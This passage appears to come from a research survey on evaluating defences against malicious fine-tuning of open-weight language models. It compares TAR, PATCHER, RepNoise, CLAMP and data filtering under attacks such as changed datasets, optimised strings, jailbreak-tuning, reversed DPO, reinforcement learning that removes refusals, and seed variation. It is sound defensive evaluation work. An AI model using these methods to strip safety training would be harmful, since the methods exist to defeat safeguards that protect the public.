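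$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G_W A^{\top} A$$

whereas full-parameter training changes it by $-\eta\, G_W$. The factor $A^{\top}A$ removes most directions and rescales the rest, much as a different optimiser would.

TAR shows that training a defence against simulated full-parameter attacks can leave it with uneven resistance to other attacks, including LoRA-style training.

Most other defences have the opposite gap. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* argues that they are built mainly to resist methods such as LoRA, and its tests of full-parameter training on Qwen2.5-1.5B fit that view. Booster's ASR on AdvBench was 57.4%, about the same as the 56.0% for ordinary safety training, and Vaccine's was higher than either. But the low-rank assumption can't be the whole explanation, because TAR was built for full-parameter attacks and did worst of all, at 91.2%.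 TAR was a baseline for the paper's own method, PATCHER, and may have been poorly tuned for this small model.

The runs in *A Few Steps Further* support the same conclusion. They used LoRA, which Vaccine and Booster supposedly anticipate, yet at the highest learning rate the models protected by either defence still became about as harmful as the undefended Llama-3.1. The attacker evidently didn't need full-parameter training to defeat the defences there. To find out what full-parameter training adds, an evaluator would attack the same defended model with each method, using the same examples and tuning the learning rate separately, and then do the same on the undefended model.

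## Changing the attacker's data

A defender builds a defence using a particular set of harmful examples, but an attacker can train on others. Data is also the only part of the attack that a customer of a fine-tuning service largely controls, so defenders need to test changes to it even when nobody plans to release the weights. The attacker can collect new examples of the same harm, reword them, use more or fewer of them, mix them with harmless text, or leave out the harmful examples.

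### Another dataset for the same harm

The simplest test replaces the attacker's dataset with an independently collected one and keeps the optimiser, loss and number of steps the same. If a defence resists the harm in general rather than just one set of examples, SGR should stay about the same.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports this test with three datasets. In the default test, PATCHER's defender and the attacker use separate parts of BeaverTails. Some of the researchers behind BeaverTails also made PKU-SafeRLHF, while Toxic-DPO comes from a different source. The table gives ASR on three sets of test prompts, first for ordinary safety training and then for PATCHER.

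| Attacker's dataset | AdvBench | BeaverTails prompts | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% → 18.2% | 38.8% → 18.1% | 58.6% → 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% → 37.1% | 29.8% → 18.8% | 66.6% → 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% → 71.4% | 25.2% → 15.7% | 71.1% → 57.3% |

On AdvBench, SGR falls from 68 to 47 to 6 as the attacker's data moves away from the defender's. The SGR of 6 reflects a difference of only 4.7 points, which is smaller than the reference runs' standard deviation of 6.2, so PATCHER shows no clear benefit there. It still helps somewhat on HEx-PHI. For Toxic-DPO, the paper reports an average reduction of 19.8% relative to the second-best method, but much of this comes from the BeaverTails prompts, which share a source with the defender's training data. Evaluators should therefore take both the attacker's data and the test prompts from sources other than the defender's.

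In the reference figures, the strongest dataset also depends on the evaluation prompts. For ordinary safety training, switching from BeaverTails to Toxic-DPO raised ASR on AdvBench but lowered it on the BeaverTails prompts.

These results don't show why PATCHER did badly against Toxic-DPO. The defender may have trained against different data from the attacker's, or Toxic-DPO may be better at overcoming this kind of defence whatever the defender trained on. To find out, an evaluator could rebuild PATCHER with Toxic-DPO in its simulated attacks, then attack it again with each dataset. If the defence now resists Toxic-DPO and fails against BeaverTails, the poor result came from the mismatch between the defender's data and the attacker's.

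Li and colleagues ran an experiment of this type on CONDNUM, the defence that slows the training of a new layer on an image classifier. They kept the attack the same but rebuilt the defence with synthetic images generated from the class names. SGR fell from 21.0 to 6.7 on Stanford Cars, from 35.6 to 6.5 on VMMRdb-196, and from 5.6 to −5.0 on Flowers-102. This matters because a defender often won't have the real harmful data, and in the most dangerous domains may not want to collect it.

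### How many harmful examples, and what to mix with them

A test should include very small training files because, according to the PATCHER paper, earlier work made a model give harmful responses by training it on only ten harmful examples. It should also include large files, because PATCHER weakened as the files grew. Averaged over several file sizes, PATCHER reduced ASR on AdvBench by 42.9% relative to ordinary safety training, compared with 67.5% in the default test, and its protection at the largest sizes must have been below that average.

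Noisier training may be the reason, but a simpler possibility is that a larger file contains more kinds of harmful request, including some that the simulated attacks did not cover. An evaluator could check this by enlarging the file without adding new kinds of request. Reporting what stayed fixed also helps, because in 2,000 steps of four examples each, a model goes through a file of 1,000 examples eight times but a file of 8,000 only once.

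The attacker separately chooses the share of harmful examples in the file, often called the poison ratio. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports that PATCHER reduced ASR by 59.0% on AdvBench, 44.0% on BeaverTails and 48.2% on HEx-PHI, averaged over the ratios it covers. It identifies 0.05 to 0.5 as the range where PATCHER helps significantly. That range is realistic for a fine-tuning service, whose customers may have to hide harmful examples among ordinary ones. An attacker with open weights doesn't need to hide them, so a test for open weights should include a file that is entirely harmful.

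The evaluation should also include mixtures of harmful and benign data, because benign examples can keep the model competent while it learns the harmful task. The attack may therefore work best at an intermediate ratio.

Changing the ratio usually changes the amount of harmful data too. If training processes 8,000 examples in total, counting repeats, a ratio of 0.05 means 400 harmful examples and a ratio of 0.5 means 4,000. To measure the effect of the benign examples, an evaluator has to hold the number of harmful examples constant and vary only the benign ones.

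The kind of benign data also matters. PATCHER's ASR was higher when the attacker mixed in general or programming instructions instead of school mathematics. Its designers think this may be because general instructions look more like the harmful examples and so interfere more with the safety training. If so, using mathematics in the default test made the attack easier to resist.

### Rewording the prompts

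An image generator learns a style from pictures paired with captions. In the original attacks on IMMA and CLAMP, every caption is "An artwork by" followed by the artist's name. Li and colleagues kept the pictures but replaced the captions with descriptions of the style that leave out the name. The new caption for Van Gogh, for example, mentions swirling brushstrokes and thick paint. Averaged over five artists, IMMA's SGR fell from 20.0 to 9.1 and CLAMP's from 29.5 to 23.6. MIMA, which protects several styles at once, fell from 20.8 to 8.2.

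This may be because of how immunisation changes the weights. Li and colleagues measured how strongly these changes act on different pieces of text, in the layers through which the text influences the picture. The changes amplified the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, other artists' names by 11 to 15, and random directions hardly at all. Much of the protection therefore depended on the name, and an attacker who never uses it avoids the strongest part of the defence. Immunising with five prompts may have failed to help because all five contained the name.

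The same idea applies to evaluating language models. If the defender's harmful requests all share a feature, such as being direct questions in English, the attacker's file should include requests without that feature.

### Blind changes and changes guided by the model

An attacker can swap a dataset or reword a prompt without looking inside the model. Someone who holds the weights can also calculate how the model will respond to a training example and alter the example accordingly. The method is the one used to make adversarial examples. The attacker leaves the weights $\theta$ fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and looks for a small change $\delta$ to each image $x$:

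$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x + \delta)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the change to any one pixel. For image generators, Li and colleagues set it to 4/255 of the brightness range, which leaves the picture's content intact.

This attack raises the loss on training images to help the model learn from them. The proposed explanation is that immunisation makes ordinary training images produce gradients that don't help the model learn. An image that the immunised model predicts badly produces a stronger and different gradient, which may move training out of the protected region. The table gives average SGR over the five artists for this attack and the others.

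| Change to the attacker's data | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Random noise | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Images from another generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Gradient-guided changes | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Captions without the artist's name | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| New images, new captions and gradient-guided changes | 6.2 | 15.5 |

The random noise is the control for the gradient-guided changes. The two have to be the same size because any change might weaken a fragile defence, and a larger one might do more damage whatever its direction. With the sizes equal, the difference between the two results is the part of the attack's effect that depends on knowing the model.

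For both defences, the noise-only control produced about half of the fall in SGR. An evaluator who compared gradient-guided images only with clean ones would have attributed the whole fall to the gradients. Adding noise requires no access to the weights, so attackers without that access could still use the noise-only version.

However, the noise in these tests was probably smaller on average than the gradient-guided changes, so the gradients may have contributed less than the table suggests. The noise was spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so its typical size was $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or 58% of the limit. Gradient-guided changes tend to push many pixels close to the limit.

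For image classifiers, Li and colleagues fixed this by changing every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ in a random direction. They also guided the attack differently, looking for changes that spread the model's features over more directions and improved a simulated version of the attacker's training. On Flowers-102 with CONDNUM, the attacker's classifier reached 71.2% accuracy with either clean or noisy images. It reached 75.9% with gradient-guided images, so in this case the attack did depend on knowing the model. The undefended model trained on the same guided images reached a slightly lower 74.9%.

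A slightly negative SGR here is not evidence that immunisation helped the attacker. Li and colleagues fitted the image changes to the immunised model and reused the same images in the reference run. An attacker with the undefended model could have fitted them to that model instead. SGR can also fall because the altered images harm the reference run. For Kelly McKernan's style under CLAMP, the undefended model's similarity score dropped by 0.028, while the immunised model's rose by 0.009. In most other cases, the immunised model's gain accounted for more of the fall in SGR.

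Another limitation of all the tests on image generators is that they score pictures against images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 made in the artist's style, not against the artist's own work. The attacker's original training images also come from that generator. Real paintings are the obvious choice for an attacker, but these results don't show how well they would work.

Combining new images, new captions and gradient-guided changes weakened the defences most on average. The combination cut IMMA's SGR for McKernan from 23.57 to −1.53, although no single change had taken it below 9. But CLAMP's SGR for the same artist fell only from 37.18 to 31.92, and new images alone lowered it slightly more than the combination did. An evaluator who adds a combined change should therefore still test each change separately.

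### Optimised strings and jailbreak-tuning

For language models, Li and colleagues altered the text of the training requests instead. They searched for a string of 20 tokens that made the immunised model less likely to refuse and more likely to give the harmful answer, then appended it to every harmful request in the attacker's training file, but not to the test requests. Across three small models protected by CLAMP and two judges, ordinary harmful fine-tuning produced harmful rates between 0.56% and 4.81%. Adding the string to the training file raised the rates to between 59.84% and 82.34%.

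The control was the best of an equal number of random strings, scored by the same objective, so it differed from the attack only in not using gradients. The table compares the three attacks on one of the models.

| Training requests | Undefended model | CLAMP | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 6% | 1.24% | 80 |
| Best random string | 25.20% | 14.34% | 44 |
| Optimised string | 57.76% | 59.84% | −4 |

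The plain attack hardly worked on the undefended model either, so CLAMP's high SGR in the first row was never good evidence of resistance.

Jailbreak-tuning is closely related to this attack. The attacker writes the harmful training requests in the style of a jailbreak prompt, such as a role-play, and pairs them with harmful answers. After fine-tuning, new requests in the same style should also get harmful answers.

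Training on jailbreak prompts is probably harder to defend against than training on plain requests. A jailbreak already makes refusal less likely, so training has less to change. A defender who used only plain requests may also have left the model's behaviour on jailbreak prompts unprotected. And the attacked model might comply only with jailbreak prompts and still refuse plain requests, so a test with plain requests would show a low attack success rate (ASR).

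A test of jailbreak-tuning has to separate the effect of the training from the effect of the prompt. The PATCHER paper tested several jailbreaks on its model without any harmful fine-tuning. One was PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. It had an ASR of 53.5% against PATCHER and 95.5% against ordinary safety training. If jailbreak-tuning with similar prompts then reached 60% against PATCHER, the fine-tuning would have added only a few percentage points.

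The evaluator therefore needs to measure ASR on both plain and jailbreak requests, before and after the attack. Fine-tuning separately on the same requests in plain wording would show whether the jailbreak style in the training file made any difference.

### Benign data alone

Harmful behaviour can also return when the training data contains nothing harmful. Safety training may change the weights only slightly, and the loss on unrelated text does not penalise undoing those changes. Ordinary users can therefore remove a safeguard by accident, and a fine-tuning service that screens for harmful examples would find nothing to block.

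In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this on circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations when a hazardous topic comes up. They measured the model's knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions, chosen as a fairly harmless substitute for knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. When they fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when combined with latent adversarial training.

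The new text was unrelated to the questions, so it can't have taught the model the answers. The knowledge must have been in the weights all along. Benign fine-tuning is therefore an easy check on any claim that a defence has removed knowledge, and the evaluator doesn't need hazardous data to run it. Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because a defence could hide the knowledge in a way that fine-tuning on unrelated text doesn't reverse.

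### When the model never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues ran the same check on models trained without most of the hazardous material, and the models' scores did not change. The team trained these 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered text. The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary. The strong version dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. In the weak version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and restored the harmless ones. Neither version noticeably reduced the models' other abilities.

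Most defences leave harmful knowledge in the weights, so an attacker needs only enough data to change how the model behaves. If the model never learned the material, the attacker's data has to supply that knowledge. Tests therefore need to vary both what the examples teach and the amount of data.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with 24,453 documents on the subjects the questions cover. They trained for two epochs, up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, in both full-parameter and LoRA runs. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and the team estimates that they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best existing defences applied after pretraining. But the team directly compared filtering only with circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and had done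 poorly in others' earlier tests.

This budget of 10,000 steps is twenty times the 500 that TAR's designers used by default, but it amounts to only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that it is small in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect good data to be the attacker's main difficulty. The documents and questions they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a suitable collection. That figure is a guess, and they say it is poorly understood how the effort put into such data affects the damage it does.

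An evaluator could examine that link by plotting accuracy against the amount of data for several kinds of material, such as research papers, textbook chapters and worked answers. The evaluator could also train on half of the hazardous topics and test on the other half. If accuracy also rises on the omitted topics, the model may have already contained the knowledge, whereas a rise only on the trained topics means the attacker probably had to teach them. The evaluator would need to repeat the run on an ordinary model to account for general improvement at answering this kind of question.

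Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, the filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They speculate that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to try to comply with a harmful request. Their own evidence is also narrow, because they tested one subject and one size of model, did not train the models to follow instructions, and used only multiple-choice questions.

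An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. To test this, the team used a language model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no model in the study resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it first and then supplied the abstract. Since the abstract contains the answer, the test measures little more than reading comprehension. But a model with a search tool could find such abstracts itself, so an evaluator should repeat this test after the fine-tuning attack.

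## Changing the training objective

The simplest attack that evaluators run on an immunised model minimises only $\mathcal{L}_h$, the prediction loss on harmful answers. But the attacker also needs the attacked model to stay capable, and this loss does not stop training from severely damaging the model's other abilities.

An attacker can also train the model to keep its abilities by minimising $\mathcal{L}_h + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c$, where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on benign examples. Mixing benign examples into the training file is equivalent, so some attacks that look like plain harmful fine-tuning already contain an ability term. For example, PATCHER's default attack uses four mathematics examples for every harmful one, which corresponds to $\lambda = 4$.

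### What the added term tests

Against a self-destruction defence, the ability term tests whether the model must lose ability as it becomes harmful. The defender may have linked the two only for the training updates made by an attacker who optimises for harmfulness alone.

An anchoring term tests whether the harmful loss stays flat along the paths that benign training takes. Suppose the defender has made the harmful gradient almost zero around the released weights, so that an attacker who trains only on harmful data barely moves them. The gradient on new benign examples usually isn't zero, so adding them to the training data moves the weights anyway. The harmful loss may rise a little at first, but the harmful gradient can become large enough to train on once the weights leave the flat region.

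Not every anchoring defence creates a flat region. Zloczower and colleagues point out that TAR's objective for refusals doesn't necessarily flatten the harmful loss. Against such a defence, the term mainly keeps the model competent while the attacker trains harder or for longer.

If $\lambda$ is too large, the model learns little harmful behaviour, so an evaluator should try several values, including zero, before concluding that a defence withstood the attack.

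### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights. At the released weights, the gradient of the harmful loss is $g_h = (1, 1)$ and the gradient of the ability loss is $g_c = (-1, 0.2)$. For small $\eta$, moving the weights by $-\eta g$ changes each loss by about $-\eta$ times the dot product of $g$ with that loss's gradient.

A harmful-only attacker steps against $g_h$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_h \approx -\eta\,(1 + 1) = -2\eta, \qquad \Delta\mathcal{L}_c \approx -\eta\,(-1 + 0.2) = +0.8\eta$$

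The model becomes more harmful and less able, which is what a self-destruction defence is for. Now let the attacker step against the sum, $g_h + g_c = (0, 1.2)$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_h \approx -1.2\eta, \qquad \Delta\mathcal{L}_c \approx -0.24\eta$$

Both losses fall. The attacker makes 40% less progress on harm per step, but the model now also gets better at ordinary tasks. This happens because the two gradients have opposite signs on the first weight and the same sign on the second, so adding them cancels the conflict. Any $\lambda$ between about 0.77 and 2.5, not just $\lambda = 1$, lowers both losses.

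Exactly opposite gradients would block the attack. If $g_c$ were $(-1, -1)$, the sum would be zero and the parameters would not change. More generally, if $g_c = -k\,g_h$ for some positive $k$, any small step changes the ability loss by $-k$ times the change in the harmful loss. A small step that lowers the harmful loss therefore raises the ability loss, whatever the value of $\lambda$ or the method used to choose the step.

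A defender gains a lot even when the gradients are only nearly opposite. If two gradients have equal length and a cosine of $-0.99$, a descent step along their sum still lowers both losses, but it lowers the harmful loss only 1% as much as a step on the harmful loss alone at the same learning rate. The attacker also has to set $\lambda$ to within about 1% of the right value. A higher learning rate recovers some of the lost speed, as long as the steps stay small enough for these approximations to hold.

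### Can the gradients stay opposite?

SEAM trains the two gradients to oppose each other, but they change as soon as the attacker moves. Let $H_h$ and $H_c$ be the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses. After a small displacement $\delta$, the gradients are approximately $g_h + H_h\delta$ and $g_c + H_c\delta$. If they start out opposite, they keep the same ratio in every direction only if

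$$H_c = -k\,H_h$$

Letting $k$ vary from place to place relaxes this condition only along $g_h$. So wherever the ability loss curves upwards, the harmful loss has to curve downwards. A well-trained model sits near a low point of its ability loss, where the loss curves upwards in many directions, and the defender would have to make the harmful loss curve downwards in all of them. Zloczower and colleagues argue that nothing enforces the condition once the weights are public.

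The attacker also chooses the benign examples. If two benign tasks have gradients that point in different directions, they can't both be exactly opposite to $g_h$. So a defender might block an ability term built from their own benign data but not one built from other tasks.

None of this proves that the combined objective will succeed. The example shows that one small step can lower both losses, but a long series of such steps may not produce a harmful and competent model. However, the attacker only needs both losses to finish below their thresholds, even if they sometimes rise during training. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a defence such as SEAM holds up, and neither version of the main paper on this attack tested SEAM.

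### Two versions of the evidence

In May 2026 Zloczower and colleagues released *One Step to the Side*, which claimed that the combined objective broke every defence they tested. The revised paper, retitled *A Few Steps Further*, omits that attack. Its attack trains on harmful answers alone, and the paper makes the narrower claim that resistance mostly erodes when the same attack runs for longer.

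The attack in the first version trained LoRA matrices for three passes through 10,000 harmful examples and 10,000 general instructions, weighted equally. The team repeated it with three seeds. For comparison, they ran the attack settings that each defence's designers had published, using harmful examples from BeaverTails. The table shows how many percentage points those published settings added to the share of harmful answers.

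| Defence | Harmful share of the attacker's data | Llama-2 | Qwen3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP | 10% | 2.9 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Vaccine | 10% | −0.2 | 2.5 | 63.6 |
| Booster | 10% | 15.7 | 10.2 | 34.0 |
| VAA | 10% | 56.5 | 43.9 | 68.4 |
| SDD | 100% | 57.0 | 68.9 | 78.5 |

The team reasoned that if a defence holds in this table but fails against the combined objective, the adaptive attack must be responsible. That rules out a badly built defence as the cause, but it doesn't show that the ability term caused the failure. CTRAP, Vaccine and Booster all held on at least some models, and the published attacks on them already used 90% benign data, which corresponds to $\lambda = 9$ in the loss. The combined attack used $\lambda = 1$, so it put less relative weight on ability than the attacks it outperformed.

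The published attack on CTRAP made 20 passes over 500 examples, about 50 of which were harmful. The combined attack processed 30 times as many harmful examples, counting repeats, at twice the learning rate. Either difference could explain why CTRAP failed.

The attacker did not need an ability term against SDD, because the defence did not self-destruct. The published attack trained every weight on just 100 harmful examples, with no benign data. It worked on all three models and lowered average ability by no more than two points. On Llama-3.1, the combined attack was weaker than the published one, raising harmful answers by 69.3 points compared with 78.5. It was also weaker against VAA on Qwen3, averaging 24 points compared with 43.9.

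So the first version is evidence that one strong attack, using a lot of both harmful and benign data, undid the defences in these particular models. Its main comparison doesn't show that the objective was the reason. The revised paper keeps to a standard learning-rate schedule and a harmful-only loss, so it supports neither the first version's attack on SDD, which began with very large steps, nor its advice to test every new defence against the combined objective. The advice is still reasonable, because the test takes little compute.

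The revised paper doesn't test the claim about the combined objective, since none of its attacks has an ability term. It does show that attackers often don't need one, because harmful-only training undid the defences on Llama-3.1. The term could help most where harmful-only training damaged the model, as with VAA on Qwen3.

An evaluator could isolate the effect by attacking that model with and without benign examples, keeping the harmful examples, the number of passes through them, the learning rate and the trained parameters the same. If only the run with benign examples produces a model that is both harmful and capable, the ability term made the difference. The benign examples also add training steps, so a further run should replace them with more passes through the harmful data.

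### Preference optimisation

Other losses act on the refusals themselves. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is a method that developers commonly use to train a model to prefer one answer to another. An attacker can use it with the preference reversed. Each training example contains a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y^+$ and a refusal $y^-$, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

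Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before the attack, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model drifts from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls when the harmful answer becomes more likely or the refusal less likely. The loss in ordinary harmful fine-tuning has no term for the refusal.

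PATCHER is a natural defence to test with a different training objective, because its simulated attacker minimises only the prediction loss on harmful answers. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports a test with 1,000 steps of DPO followed by 1,000 steps of ordinary harmful fine-tuning. It also reports results for gradient ascent, the attack that first trains a model away from its own refusals. The attack success rate (ASR) is averaged over the three sets of test prompts.

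| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default attack | 51.1% | 20.9% | 59 |
| Gradient ascent, 500 steps | 36.5% | 29.9% | 18 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 46.8% | 44.6% | 5 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 40.7% | 42.1% | −3 |

On average, DPO more than doubled PATCHER's ASR but did slightly worse than the default attack against ordinary safety training. It therefore seems to exploit something particular to PATCHER rather than simply being a stronger attack. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, PATCHER still had a lower ASR than ordinary safety training on AdvBench (36.4% compared with 53.2%), but a higher one on the BeaverTails and HEx-PHI prompts.

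Gradient ascent gives no clear result, because PATCHER leads by about seven points after 500 steps but trails by about as much in the 200-step version.

PATCHER's designers also tracked the probabilities of refusals and harmful answers during DPO. After about 500 steps, PATCHER's refusals had become much less likely, although its probability of giving harmful answers had not levelled off, unlike that of the model with ordinary safety training. Under the simulated attack, by contrast, the loss on safe answers stayed low. They conclude that the two losses push the weights in different directions and that PATCHER learned to withstand only one of them. They suggest adding other losses to the simulated attacks, as an adaptive defender would.

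That explanation is plausible, but the test changed the data as well as the objective. Four-fifths of the default attack's training data is mathematics, while the DPO examples are all built from harmful requests. PATCHER's advantage is clearest when at most half of the training file is harmful, so part of the drop may come from the missing mathematics. Running ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful requests for 2,000 steps would separate the two explanations. The paper also reports no ability scores for these attacks, so some of the attacked models may have been unusable.

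### Reinforcement learning

Both prediction loss and DPO need somebody to supply the harmful answers. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, a reward function $r$ scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big]$$

To use reinforcement learning (RL), the attacker needs a list of requests and a way to grade responses, often another language model. Because the reward applies to a whole answer, it can favour answers that are both harmful and coherent. A grader that gives no credit for gibberish penalises an attack that wrecks the model. RL also reinforces text that the model already tends to produce, so the weight changes are less likely to damage unrelated skills.

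Most immunisation methods assume that the attacker will use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on supplied answers. *Token Buncher* (2025) points out this assumption and cites preliminary experiments in which reinforcement learning (RL) readily got past existing defences. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2025) reports that malicious RL quickly eroded refusals in several models. *Bait* (2026) reports that harmful RL was more destructive than harmful supervised fine-tuning, both in its own results and in several concurrent studies of agents, which are models that act through software tools. It attributes the difference to the attacker's ability to break the safety training while preserving the model's capability.

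All three papers propose defences against RL, which gives some incentive to present it as a serious threat. A comparison between RL and supervised fine-tuning also depends on what the evaluator holds equal. RL has to generate many answers for each update, so it can take far more computing time for the same number of steps.

An RL attack can make a defence look better than it is. If the model always refuses, every answer gets the same low reward and training has nothing to reinforce. Suppose an immunised model complies in one answer in a thousand, and the attacker samples 16 answers per request. Only about 1.6% of requests would get a compliant answer. The attack could fail for lack of examples to reward, even though supervised fine-tuning would have worked on the same model. Evaluators should report how often the model earned a high reward during training, as well as the final ASR.

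### Removing refusals and eliciting ability

OpenAI used RL to attack its open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss before releasing it, to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good RL infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much stronger than the one in most immunisation papers.

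Wallace and colleagues separated two things that such an attacker might do, one of which is to remove refusals. They added a stage of RL that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. This brought refusal rates close to 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They say this took only mild tuning.

The attacker can also try to raise the model's ability in a dangerous field. For biology, the team gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a prepared system. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training. Capability training does not require harmful text, because ordinary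 training in science or computer security can teach the same skills.

A test score can rise because the model stops refusing or because it gains new ability. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the biology training, it beat the human expert baseline. Much of that jump must come from the lost refusals, since the zero didn't measure what the model knew. The released model rarely refused questions on the other three internal biology tests, so gains there are better evidence of new ability. On debugging protocols, the model still fell short of human experts, even with training data aimed at that weakness.

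The biology-trained model scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of the four internal tests and one point higher on the fourth. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The cybersecurity version also did worse than o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

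They did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do. Correcting it would make the added risk from gpt-oss look smaller. But the risk could also be larger than estimated, because the "worst case" is the worst that one team achieved with its own methods, and a better attack could still exist. The conclusion about added risk also applies only to the models available in 2025.

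The study used gpt-oss, which had ordinary safety training that OpenAI expected attackers could undo, so it isn't a test of immunisation. Its design is still useful for testing a defence. An evaluator can measure the same model in three states: as released, after training that only removes refusals, and after training that also builds ability in the dangerous field, with a reference run for each attack. If the dangerous ability appears as soon as the refusals are removed, the defence was only hiding it. If it appears only after specialist training, the evaluator has to compare how much training that took with how much an undefended model needs to gain the same ability.

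The defender's claim determines which attack matters most. Removing refusals is the right test when the claim is a low ASR. If the defence is meant to restrict knowledge, as TAR's biosecurity version is, wrong answers from a model that complies don't refute the claim, and the evaluator needs to try capability training before accepting it.

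## Changing the pipeline around the training run

Two people can fine-tune the same model on the same examples, with the same loss and optimiser, and still end up with different models because their pipelines differ. One may have used different training software, formatted the prompts differently, split the run into stages or altered the weights before starting. Some of these changes are deliberate attacks, but many are accidental, and a defence that fails under accidental changes is unlikely to withstand an attacker.

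### Accidental differences

Training software sets many details by default, such as how to average the loss. Suppose a batch contains two harmful examples, one with a 10-token answer and one with a 90-token answer. Software that averages over all the tokens gives the long answer 90% of the weight, while software that averages each answer first gives it 50%. The attacker's settings may be identical in both cases. Programs also differ in whether they train on the prompt as well as the answer, where they cut off long examples and how they shuffle the data.

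Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise and TAR while varying the random seed, the training software and the prompt template. They found that TAR's resistance to a 1,000-step attack depended on the order in which the software shuffled the examples. They caution against relying too heavily on such defences in their current state.

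Later results on RepNoise illustrate how much a seed can matter. BECON's designers first compared it with RepNoise using one seed, and RepNoise did better in two attack settings. They then ran both defences in those settings with two more seeds. The table gives the harm scores after the attack from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. Lower scores are better for the defender.

| Attack setting | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
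|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes through the data | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 passes through the data | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

At a learning rate of 0.00005, RepNoise left less than a third as much harm as BECON with the first seed, but more harm than BECON with each of the other two. BECON's designers reran only the settings in which their own method had lost, so the comparison is slightly one-sided, but RepNoise is clearly unstable across seeds.

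*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the RepNoise defence, also reports that its effectiveness depends on the random seed. With a seed of 17, RepNoise withstood three passes through 10,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of 0.00008, but with a seed of 7 it failed after a single pass at that rate. The paper uses the customary seed of 42 for its main results and omits averages over seeds because the method is so sensitive to the choice of seed. It acknowledges this as a limitation.

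A defender can build several versions of a model and release the most resistant one, while an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the most harmful result. An evaluator should therefore test the two sources of variation separately, first attacking one immunised model with several seeds, then rebuilding the defence with several seeds and attacking each version. Changing both seeds together would show that the results vary, but not which side can exploit the variation.

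The updated version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* responds to Qi and colleagues. It confirms that the order of the examples matters and identifies the software bug that had hidden this from TAR's designers. It also traces a weakness Qi and colleagues found, which depended on the model's input, to TAR's training dataset. TAR's designers cleaned the dataset and retrained the models with the same method and settings, and the weakness no longer appeared.

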